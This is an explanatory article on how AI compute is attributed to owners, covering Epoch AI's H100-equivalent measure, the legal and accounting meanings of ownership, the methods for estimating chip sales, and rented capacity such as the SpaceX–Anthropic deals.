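# Who owns the world's AI compute: how chips are attributed to cloud companies, AI labs and joint ventures

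## The parties to an AI data center and what each can own

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of processors that train and run AI models. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars, and several companies often share the cost. A developer may own the building and a cloud company the processors, while a bank holds a claim on either. The whole site may be used under contract by an AI lab, which is a company or division that develops frontier AI models, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Calculating how much of the world's computing capacity, or "compute", belongs to each company therefore requires an attribution rule, a convention that decides which company a processor counts for. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI credited more than 70% of the world's AI compute to five American companies. That share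 depends on the attribution rule as well as on the number of processors.

### AI chips and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models. Nvidia, the largest seller, makes graphics processing units (GPUs). Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and the Trainium. AI labs use these chips to do research, train models and run the finished models for customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026).

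One chip can be several times faster than another, so a bare count of chips misleads. Epoch AI converts each fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated speed:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

Epoch AI rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. These operations use numbers of eight binary digits, which makes them fast but imprecise. Epoch AI chose this format because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs use it. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice this speed, but the H100 reaches that only with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros, so Epoch AI halves the number. For chips that cannot calculate in 8 bits, it uses the 16-bit speed.

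Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion operations per second, about 0.66 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as roughly 656,000 H100e. Two companies with a million chips each can therefore differ in computing power by a factor of 3.5.

The measure relies on the speed listed on a chip's data sheet and leaves out memory, networking and software, all of which affect how fast the chip trains a real model. Epoch AI itself notes this limitation when it compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's.

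### The layers of one facility

A developer secures the land and power for a data center and puts up the buildings, usually with other people's money. Investors buy shares in the project and bear its losses, while lenders receive interest and generally have a claim on the assets if the payments stop. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, has a company in each of these roles. Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. The developer Crusoe (2025) announced a $15 billion joint venture with funds of the investment firm Blue Owl and with Primary Digital Infrastructure to pay for eight buildings. JPMorgan Chase arranged the construction loans, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis' press release *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development*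 (2025).

A different party buys the chips and servers. A chip vendor such as Nvidia sells them, often through a server maker, and keeps no claim on them unless it also invests in the buyer. The buyer is most often a cloud company, which rents out computing capacity. Most of the biggest cloud companies are hyperscalers, the largest builders of data centers. The hyperscalers are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta (which has no cloud division) and, in most counts, Oracle. Newer and smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips are called neoclouds, and the largest is CoreWeave. Oracle is the buyer at Abilene. It agreed to lease the site for 15 years and planned to buy about 400,000 Nvidia chips and lease the computing power to OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes.

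The computing hardware in an AI data center costs more than the site that houses it. Epoch AI's cost model assigns $26 billion per gigawatt to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. Abilene has 824 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, so the model estimates about $21 billion of hardware and about $10 billion of real estate. The partners' own figure for their venture is about 50% higher than the model's real estate estimate, which uses the same price per watt for every site.

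A data center also needs an operator to run it from day to day. Crusoe (2024) said that it would design, build and operate the first two Abilene buildings. Oracle owns the chips there but does not operate the facility, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Epoch AI treats neighboring buildings as one data center if they share either a hardware owner or a facility operator, so both roles can affect where a site's boundary is drawn.

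A tenant is a company that has contracted to use chips or a building that another company owns. At Abilene, Oracle is the tenant of the buildings and OpenAI is the tenant of the chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI listed the campus at about 1,019,000 H100e, with Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

That division of roles is common but not fixed. Oracle (2026) reported in June that under some of its large AI contracts the customer had prepaid for the GPUs, and under others the customer had bought the GPUs and supplied them to Oracle. Together, these contracts covered $75 billion of hardware. Under the second kind, the tenant can own chips that the cloud company runs. Meta owns a large fleet of chips and rents more capacity from Google and CoreWeave. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, now also rents out capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google.

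The last layer is the workloads, meaning the programs that run on the chips. A lab's models sometimes run on capacity that is not the lab's. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a lab may be unable to move such capacity to research even though its models run on the chips.

A data center's investors are publicly known much less often than its chip owner or users. Epoch AI's database of 96 data centers has separate entries for the chip owner, users, investors, construction companies and energy companies. It lists a chip owner for 86 sites, a user for 71 and investors for only 10.

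### Joint ventures and special-purpose vehicles

A joint venture is a company that two or more partners own in stated shares. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company that its sponsors create to hold the assets, contracts and debt of a single transaction. A project can use both. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* describes a structure in which a private credit firm, which lends or invests outside the public markets, takes a majority stake in a joint venture and a hyperscaler takes a minority stake. The joint venture owns all of an SPV, which owns the land, the servers and everything else on the site.

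This structure appeals to hyperscalers because it replaces a large upfront purchase with yearly expenses and keeps most of the borrowing off their balance sheets. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, describes how it works. The sponsors put in equity, and the SPV borrows the rest from private lenders. The hyperscaler signs a long lease or a commitment to buy capacity, often adds guarantees, and makes payments that service the SPV's debt. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations resemble debt in everything except how they are accounted for.

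### Five meanings of "owner"

**Legal title** is the simplest meaning of ownership. The owner is the company that holds the chips as its property and can sell them or pledge them to a lender, within the limits of its contracts. If a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) holds the title, the owner may be a little-known company with no staff.

**Share of equity** divides the SPV's chips among its shareholders. A partner with 20% of the shares is credited with 20% of the chips, whether or not it has any say in their use.

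**Consolidation** is the accounting decision to report another entity's assets and debts as one's own. It depends on control, which a majority of the shares does not always give. Under the international rule, the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), an investor controls an entity if it can direct the activities that most affect the entity's returns, its own returns vary with the entity's results, and it can use its power to change its own returns. If two investors must act together to direct those activities, neither controls the entity alone, so neither consolidates it.

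The American rule, set by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB, 2015), is similar. It assigns a "variable interest entity", a category that covers many SPVs, to the party that both directs the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and stands to bear significant losses or receive significant benefits. This party may be a lender or guarantor that owns no shares.

Renting an asset does not usually give the customer control of the entity that leases it out. In 2015 the committee that interprets the international rules considered an entity that leases a single asset to a single customer. The entity's returns depend on whether the customer pays and on what the asset is worth when the lease ends. The right to use the asset does not typically let the customer make decisions about either, though other terms of the contract might. Control can also change during a deal.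 The committee held in 2013 that the parties must reassess control if a borrower breaks its loan terms and a lender's dormant rights come into force.

The **operator** is the company that runs the equipment. It can handle every server and still work entirely on someone else's instructions.

**Right of use** belongs to the tenant. The IFRS Foundation defines a lease by the customer's right to control an identified asset for a period in return for payment. According to IAS Plus' guide *IFRS 16*, the customer must be able to direct the asset's use and take substantially all the economic benefit, and the contract is not a lease if the supplier has a real right to substitute another asset throughout the period. News reports tend to describe both leases and service contracts as "renting". A lab that takes one particular hall of chips for five years may well have a lease, while a lab that buys a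 quantity of computing each month, from whichever machines the cloud company chooses, probably has a service contract.

### An invented facility

Suppose a site called Redwater has chips with a capacity of 100,000 H100e. An SPV, Redwater LLC, holds title to them. Alder, an investment fund, owns 80% of the SPV, and Cumulo, a cloud company, owns 20%. Cumulo manages the SPV and decides when to sell the chips and who rents them next. It has also given the SPV a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay if the chips are worth less than an agreed sum when the current lease ends. Plainsite, a contractor, runs the servers and the cooling for a fee. Quill, an AI lab, has the sole right to use every chip for five years. A bank has lent the SPV most of the money.

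| Meaning of "owner" | Who counts as the owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Redwater LLC, the SPV | 100,000 |
| Share of equity | Alder, the fund | 80,000 |
| | Cumulo, the cloud company | 20,000 |
| Consolidation | Cumulo, the cloud company | 100,000 |
| Operation | Plainsite, the contractor | 100,000 |
| Right of use | Quill, the lab | 100,000 |

Cumulo would probably consolidate the SPV despite its small stake, because it makes the SPV's important decisions and could lose a lot on the guarantee. Plainsite acts as an agent for others, so it would not consolidate the SPV. The bank is not in the table, although it may be able to seize the chips if the SPV defaults.

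If one clause were changed so that Alder and Cumulo had to agree on every sale and every new lease, neither would consolidate the SPV under the international rule. Neither partner's consolidated assets would then include the chips, though Quill would still run its models on them. The rows of the table add up to 500,000 H100e, five times what is on the site, because they count the same chips more than once. A total that adds Quill's figure from one announcement to Cumulo's from another will also count the same chips twice.

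### Epoch AI's working definition

The stated goal of the AI Chip Owners dataset is to describe which companies control the world's AI compute. Epoch AI wrote it for researchers, policymakers and the public, and advises against using it to work out what assets a company has in the financial sense. It attributes ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", and it follows three conventions:

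- If a lab or another company rents capacity from a cloud company, the chips count for the cloud company.
- If outside investors co-own a data center or its chips, the chips still count for the technology company.
- If a company pledges its chips as collateral, which a lender may seize and sell on default, they go on counting for that company.

Under the second convention, all of Redwater's 100,000 H100e would presumably go to Cumulo. This matches the accounting here only by coincidence, because the convention does not depend on who consolidates or on the size of the technology company's stake. Epoch AI says it assigns Colossus 2, a data center that xAI owns jointly with outside investors, to xAI alone for simplicity.

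The conventions also match the word "control" only loosely. Cumulo decides who gets the chips in five years, but until then Quill decides what they compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) states that the dataset tracks ownership, not usage. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of usage, which it presented in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Loose conventions are more practical because a researcher would need the contracts to apply the test of title or of consolidation, and companies keep most of those secret. A researcher can apply Epoch AI's rules with little more than sales figures, earnings calls and press reports.

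## From chip sales to named owners

No public register lists who holds each AI chip, so Epoch AI starts from chip vendors' sales. It estimates how many chips of each type exist, assigns a share of them to each large buyer, and puts the rest in a category called "Other". Most of the work is in attributing Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing capacity and has many customers.

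### Counting the chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data explains how to get from one to the other. Nvidia's data center division had revenue of $115.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Without networking equipment, $102.3 billion of "compute" revenue remains, of which software and cloud services make up another 1% to 5%. Nvidia's comments on its earnings indicate roughly how the rest divides among chip models. Dividing each model's revenue by its average price gives a number of chips:

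chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × the model's share of sales ÷ average price

For example, the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, made up about 13% of sales in that fiscal year, at an average price of about $12,200. If 97% of compute revenue came from hardware, Nvidia sold a little over one million H20s. Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts also estimated about one million for 2024, but this is only a partial check because Epoch AI used the same report to estimate the price.

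Chip prices are hard to determine because press reports mix the price of a bare chip with that of a finished server, which costs more. Epoch AI uses $25,000 to $32,000 per chip for Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) sold in 2024, and $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the 460,000 missing Blackwell chips would equal about 1.15 million H100e, and the surplus of Hopper chips offsets only 300,000 of that. The real gap may be smaller. Epoch AI says one possible explanation is that Nvidia sold more of the cheaper, slower Blackwell versions than the model assumes.

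Epoch AI uses different methods for the other vendors. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's payments from Broadcom's earnings calls and press reports, and the price of a TPU from its production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI relies mainly on a volume Amazon disclosed. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the Nvidia estimates are the most reliable and the Trainium estimates are the least reliable.

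Revisions to these estimates can be as large as a whole company's fleet. Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 estimate from about 2.5 million chips to about 1.4 million because of Amazon's disclosure, according to its *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data. At 0.66 H100e per chip, that removed more than 700,000 H100e. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of TPU capacity by 36% after changing its assumptions about how quickly Google had moved to faster TPU models.

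### Splitting Nvidia's sales

Nvidia does not publish how much each hyperscaler buys, but it has several times disclosed its largest customers' combined share of data center revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data collects these disclosures. In three quarters ending between January and July 2025, "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of that revenue. In the quarter ending in January 2026, "hyperscalers" accounted for slightly more than half.

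Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta. If Epoch AI is right, the four companies bought about half of Nvidia's data center products in early 2025, and a year later the five bought a similar share. Nvidia said that its other customers had led the growth in the latest quarter.

Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI combined these sources into rounded averages. It then converted them from shares of total revenue to shares of data center revenue, assuming that data centers brought in 88% of the total and that hyperscalers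 buy no gaming chips.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI had no newer analyst estimates for 2025, so it adjusted the older shares to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital expenditure, the money they spend on buildings and equipment. This spending is most informative for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, the proportion of its capital expenditure going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, even though AI was presumably driving that expenditure up. With a share of 13% to 14%, the proportion rises slightly, which is more plausible. The method works less well for Google and Amazon because both also build data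 centers for their own chips, and Amazon's spending includes warehouses.

Oracle's share is less certain because only Omdia had estimated it. Oracle's capital expenditure was about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's. On that basis, Oracle would account for about 6% of Nvidia's data center revenue. But Oracle leases its buildings and spends the "vast majority" of its capital expenditure on equipment, so Epoch AI raised the estimate to 7% or 8%. Two companies with the same capital expenditure can therefore own quite different numbers of chips if one leases its buildings and the other doesn't.

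The Abilene campus provides a rough check on Oracle's estimated share of 7% to 8%, which implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. About 250,000 H100e, or roughly half that amount, were in place at Abilene by September. Epoch AI finds that fraction plausible because OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer but not its only AI customer.

### The discount for large buyers

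A hyperscaler's share of Nvidia's revenue differs slightly from its share of the chips. American hyperscalers don't need the slower models designed for China, so Epoch AI divides only the other models among them. Hyperscalers also pay less per chip. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that they pay 5% to 10% less for servers than neoclouds do.

Let P be the full price, d the discount and h the hyperscalers' share of the market. A hyperscaler pays P × (1 − d) for a chip and everyone else pays P. The average price is then:

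average price = h × P × (1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P × (1 − h×d)

Dividing the average price by the hyperscalers' price shows how many more chips a hyperscaler gets for each dollar than the average price would suggest:

factor = P × (1 − h×d) ÷ [P × (1 − d)] = (1 − h×d) ÷ (1 − d)

Hyperscalers make up about half of the market, so h = 0.5. Epoch AI multiplies each hyperscaler's chip count by a factor between about 1.03 (0.975 ÷ 0.95, for a 5% discount) and 1.06 (0.95 ÷ 0.90, for a 10% discount). A hyperscaler with 20% of the revenue from these models therefore gets between 20.5% and 21.1% of the chips. This lowers the count for other customers. At a 10% discount, they provide half of the revenue but get only about 47% of the chips.

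The h in this formula is a share of chips, but Nvidia reports a share of revenue. Correcting for this would lower the larger factor from 1.056 to 1.053, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty about prices.

### How the ranges arise

Most of the inputs are ranges, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value from each range, calculates every company's fleet, and repeats this many times. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI publishes the median result, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of a 90% confidence interval. In the underlying sales data, the top of an interval is typically about twice the bottom.

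Two companies' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt about which company has more. If Nvidia has sold between 8 and 12 million H100e, a company that bought 25% of them has between 2.0 and 3.0 million, and a company that bought 20% has between 1.6 and 2.4 million. The intervals overlap, but the first company has more whatever the total is.

The intervals reflect uncertainty about sales and shares, but not about the attribution rule. Every run of the simulation counts a chip that a lab rents as the cloud company's, so a different rule could move a company's figure far outside its published interval.

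### Fleets that Epoch AI counts separately

For xAI, Epoch AI looks at data centers instead of sales. Nearly all of the chips xAI owns are at two sites in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Epoch AI tracks the capacity of such sites by date, and puts Colossus 1 at 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. Together the two sites had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. xAI probably owned more, since the count mostly leaves out chips that had arrived but were not yet running. Epoch AI separately estimates that xAI used 615,000 H100e that December, with a range of 551,000 to 700,000.

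CoreWeave has published enough for a more detailed count. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. It therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. An H100 itself draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and its supporting equipment account for the difference.

In 2025 CoreWeave stopped giving the number of GPUs and reported only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts by the end of the year. Epoch AI converted the additional power into chips in three steps:

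1. It assumed that CoreWeave bought chip models in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China.
2. It allowed for the time between purchase and use, which it put at one quarter in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year.
3. It divided each model's share of the new power by the power needed per chip, about 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 watts for a B300.

This gives about 247,000 additional GPUs in 2025 and a running fleet of about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e. Two comparisons support the result. At typical rental prices, such a fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. If CoreWeave fitted as much computing capacity into each megawatt as the Abilene campus does, it would have about 734,000 H100e.

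CoreWeave also had chips waiting for power at the end of the year. Epoch AI estimated their number from the company's spending plans for early 2026. With these chips, CoreWeave's fleet comes to about 520,000 GPUs or 852,000 H100e, with a range of 811,000 to 866,000 H100e. (Epoch AI's text describes the waiting chips as 79,000 GPUs. That does not fit its own totals, though 79,000 H100e roughly would.)

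CoreWeave's total includes chips in storage, while xAI's mostly excludes them. CoreWeave leads xAI by about 300,000 H100e in these figures, but its lead in running chips was only about 230,000 H100e.

Google's and Amazon's chips are easier to attribute. Epoch AI counts all TPUs through 2025 as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's, including those that labs rent. It knew of no direct Trainium sales to other companies, and it assumed that Broadcom had delivered few or no TPUs to anyone but Google by the end of 2025. The TPU assumption no longer holds, because Broadcom was shipping TPUs for Anthropic by the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

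There is much less evidence on AMD, a smaller rival of Nvidia. Omdia estimated that in 2024 Meta bought about half of the MI300X chips, AMD's main AI chip, and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch AI extends these shares to 2025 with wide ranges, from 30% to 60% for Meta. Epoch AI leaves out the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Both companies make far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do, according to Epoch AI, though Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands.

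### What "Other" contains

The five hyperscalers own about 60% of the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips. CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese customers own a smaller share, and roughly a quarter belongs to owners that Epoch AI groups as "Other". Dozens of neoclouds, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, may own most of the capacity in this category. It also includes research organizations, such as the American national laboratories, and companies that buy chips for their own models. Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025, is in "Other" only to keep the charts simple.

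Another large group is what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States support to build national computing capacity. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Companies, often neoclouds, own most of them, so adding the sovereign AI figure to a figure for neoclouds would count many chips twice.

Because "Other" is a remainder, an error in a named company's count can end up there. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data says that, until a correction on April 15, 2026, Oracle's Nvidia chips had not been properly subtracted from "Other". This inflated both the category and the world total by about 1 million H100e, which made the total 5% too large. The error may be why Epoch AI once put the five hyperscalers' share of the world's compute at "about two-thirds" and now puts it at 71%, since a total that is 5% too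 large would reduce 71% to 68%.

### Sold, delivered and running

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its direct customer, often a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro that builds the chips into servers and sells them on. The direct customers in Nvidia's filings are therefore often not the companies that end up with the chips. About 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, but Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data center revenue from these customers was for buyers in the United States and Europe.

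Nvidia estimates purchases by such "indirect customers" from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. It reported that one indirect customer accounted for about 19% of total revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a LessWrong post, names Microsoft as the main candidate. A year later, Bloomberg's analysts attributed the same share to Microsoft. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's statements about hyperscalers also cover these indirect purchases. If they covered only direct sales, the hyperscalers' true share would be more than half.

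A chip may not be used until weeks or months after the server maker receives it, because the server maker has to assemble and deliver the server and the data center has to install it. Sales are growing so fast that this deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale and its first use, makes a big difference to how many of the chips sold are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these would have been running if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

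The lag also affects comparisons between companies. Google's fleet falls from about 5 million H100e to about 4 million if we allow three months for installation. The figure for xAI hardly changes, because it already counts running chips. The lag therefore raises xAI's share from less than 3% of chips sold to more than 3% of chips running.

Epoch AI does not attribute Nvidia's inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, to any owner. It still counts chips that owners have retired, but these are probably a small part of the total because most of the capacity is recent.

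A count of installed clusters avoids some of these problems. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists Nvidia GPUs by owner or operator and by whether they are deployed, being installed or only announced. Like Epoch AI, it does not count a tenant's chips a second time. But a list of known clusters can miss unreported chips that a method based on Nvidia's revenue would include.

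### The largest owners at the end of 2025

Google owned the most AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total. Microsoft came second.

| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | Payments to Broadcom for TPUs; share of Nvidia's revenue |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
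| Amazon | about 2.5 million | Trainium volumes; share of Nvidia's revenue |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | Power capacity and chip counts |
| xAI | about 550,000 | Capacity of two data centers |

About three quarters of Google's capacity comes from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Google's lead therefore depends on the TPU estimate, which Epoch AI raised by more than a third in January. The estimate is almost 4 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Even at the bottom of that range, Google's total would be more than 4 million, still above the median estimate for Microsoft.

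The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

These were still Epoch AI's newest shares for the five hyperscalers in late November 2026, although it had updated its sales data that month. Fleets have grown a great deal in the meantime. The computing capacity vendors sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold per year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e, roughly half the capacity of all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025.

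## Capacity that labs rent from cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the list of the largest owners because they rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the companies that supply them. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mostly on Amazon and Google in 2025, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. xAI is on the list because it owned most of the chips it used, although OpenAI had access to far more computing capacity.

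### The case for counting the provider

A company that buys a chip can rent it to many customers over time, even several in one day. Anyone who adds up the chips that customers use therefore has to check that none is counted twice. Counting purchases avoids this problem because each chip is attributed to only one buyer.

The rule also suits the evidence, because labs that rent chips barely appear in vendors' revenue. Nvidia did tell investors that an "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue in the year to January 2026 by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in the same words. But Nvidia gave no figure, and the chips behind that revenue already counted toward the totals of the cloud companies that bought them.

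Control is another argument for attributing rented chips to the provider, since the provider decides who gets them when a contract ends. SpaceX told investors that it could rent out unused capacity and later reallocate it to its own projects, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). SpaceX also chose which site to rent out. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that SpaceX moved its own training work to the newer Colossus 2 and gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1.

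### The case against

The argument from control weakens as contracts get longer. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls five-year contracts typical, and Epoch AI assumes that the chips at Colossus 1 lose their accounting value over six years. A company that writes off its chips over six years and rents them out for the first five can reassign them only in the last year, when much faster chips will be on sale.

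Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana is a harder case for the rule than anything SpaceX owns. Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, were running there at the end of 2025. Amazon reportedly built the campus for Anthropic, which is presumably the only user or by far the largest. Anthropic's current agreement with Amazon runs until April 2036, and Anthropic can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

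All 470,000 H100e count toward Amazon's total. If they counted toward Anthropic's instead, Amazon's total would fall from about 2.5 million H100e to about 2.0 million, behind Meta's. Anthropic, which has no entry under the current rule, would come close to xAI's total.

A different rule could assign chips to the tenant whenever it rents a whole site on a long contract. That would describe Rainier better, but someone would have to decide whether three years is long enough and whether 90% of a site counts as all of it. A researcher would also need the length, scope and exit terms of every large contract, most of which are secret. SpaceX and Anthropic disclosed some of these terms in 2026 because both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

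### Colossus 1 and its tenant

Colossus 1 is a converted appliance factory in Memphis that xAI filled with chips in 2024 and 2025. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes SpaceX as the owner and operator of both Colossus sites. SpaceX owned chips at Colossus 1 before buying the building. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, it was still leasing the building when it rented the computing capacity to Anthropic, and bought the building for $185 million later that month.

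SpaceX gives the number of GPUs at Colossus 1 as over 220,000. Epoch AI counts 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwell chips, the latter at about 2.53 H100e each:

200,000 × 1 + 30,000 × 2.53 ≈ 276,000 H100e

SpaceX signed its agreements with Anthropic on May 3, 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. The announcement three days later mentioned only Colossus 1, but the contract covers about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, so about 95,000 must be at Colossus 2. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company would add GB200s, which are Blackwell chips, at that site. If the 95,000 GPUs are Blackwell chips, they provide about 240,000 H100e and bring the contract's total to roughly 516,000 H100e, almost twice the capacity of Colossus 1.

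Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity online. The payments total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

Anthropic has since committed to much more. According to Tom's Hardware, its prospectus puts the SpaceX agreements at up to $120.5 billion and the monthly fee at about $3.1 billion after full delivery, which was due in December 2026.

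### Google and Reflection

Google, the largest owner of AI chips, also agreed in June 2026 to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, from October 2026 through June 2029. The total is about $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google wants the capacity for its Gemini models, according to Measured AI. The startup Reflection AI signed a smaller contract with SpaceX the same month.

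| Tenant | Chips | Monthly fee | Term | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms of May 2026 | about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 2 | $1.25 billion | through May 2029 | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| Anthropic, expanded terms | Nvidia GPUs | about $3.1 billion at full delivery | into 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | about 110,000 GPUs | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | 90 days' notice, after December 31, 2026 |
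| Reflection | GB300 GPUs at Colossus 2 | $150 million | July 2026 through 2029 | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |

Google pays more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic did under its first terms, about $8,400 a month compared with $3,800. Most of the gap comes from the mix of chips, since Google's are presumably all Blackwells and most of Anthropic's were older Hoppers. Per H100e, Google pays about $3,300 a month and Anthropic paid about $2,400.

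Both prices are high. Anthropic's works out to about $3.30 per H100e per hour, while Epoch AI puts typical prices for long contracts in August 2025 at $1.30 to $1.60. The right to end the contract early and the shortage of chips may each explain part of the premium. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing capacity than it had.

At $2,400 to $3,300 per H100e per month, Anthropic's expanded contract of $3.1 billion a month pays for about 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring the two sites to about 2.1 million. Anthropic would then be using roughly half of SpaceX's fleet, but the whole fleet would still count as SpaceX's in the ownership data.

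### What the notice periods change

Colossus 1 resembles Rainier in that Anthropic uses the whole site, but the exit terms are very different. Either party can end the expanded SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice once the initial periods are over, so from early 2027 SpaceX could give notice and have the chips back about three months later. The rental rule therefore fits Colossus 1 fairly well, even though SpaceX has no capacity left there for its own models.

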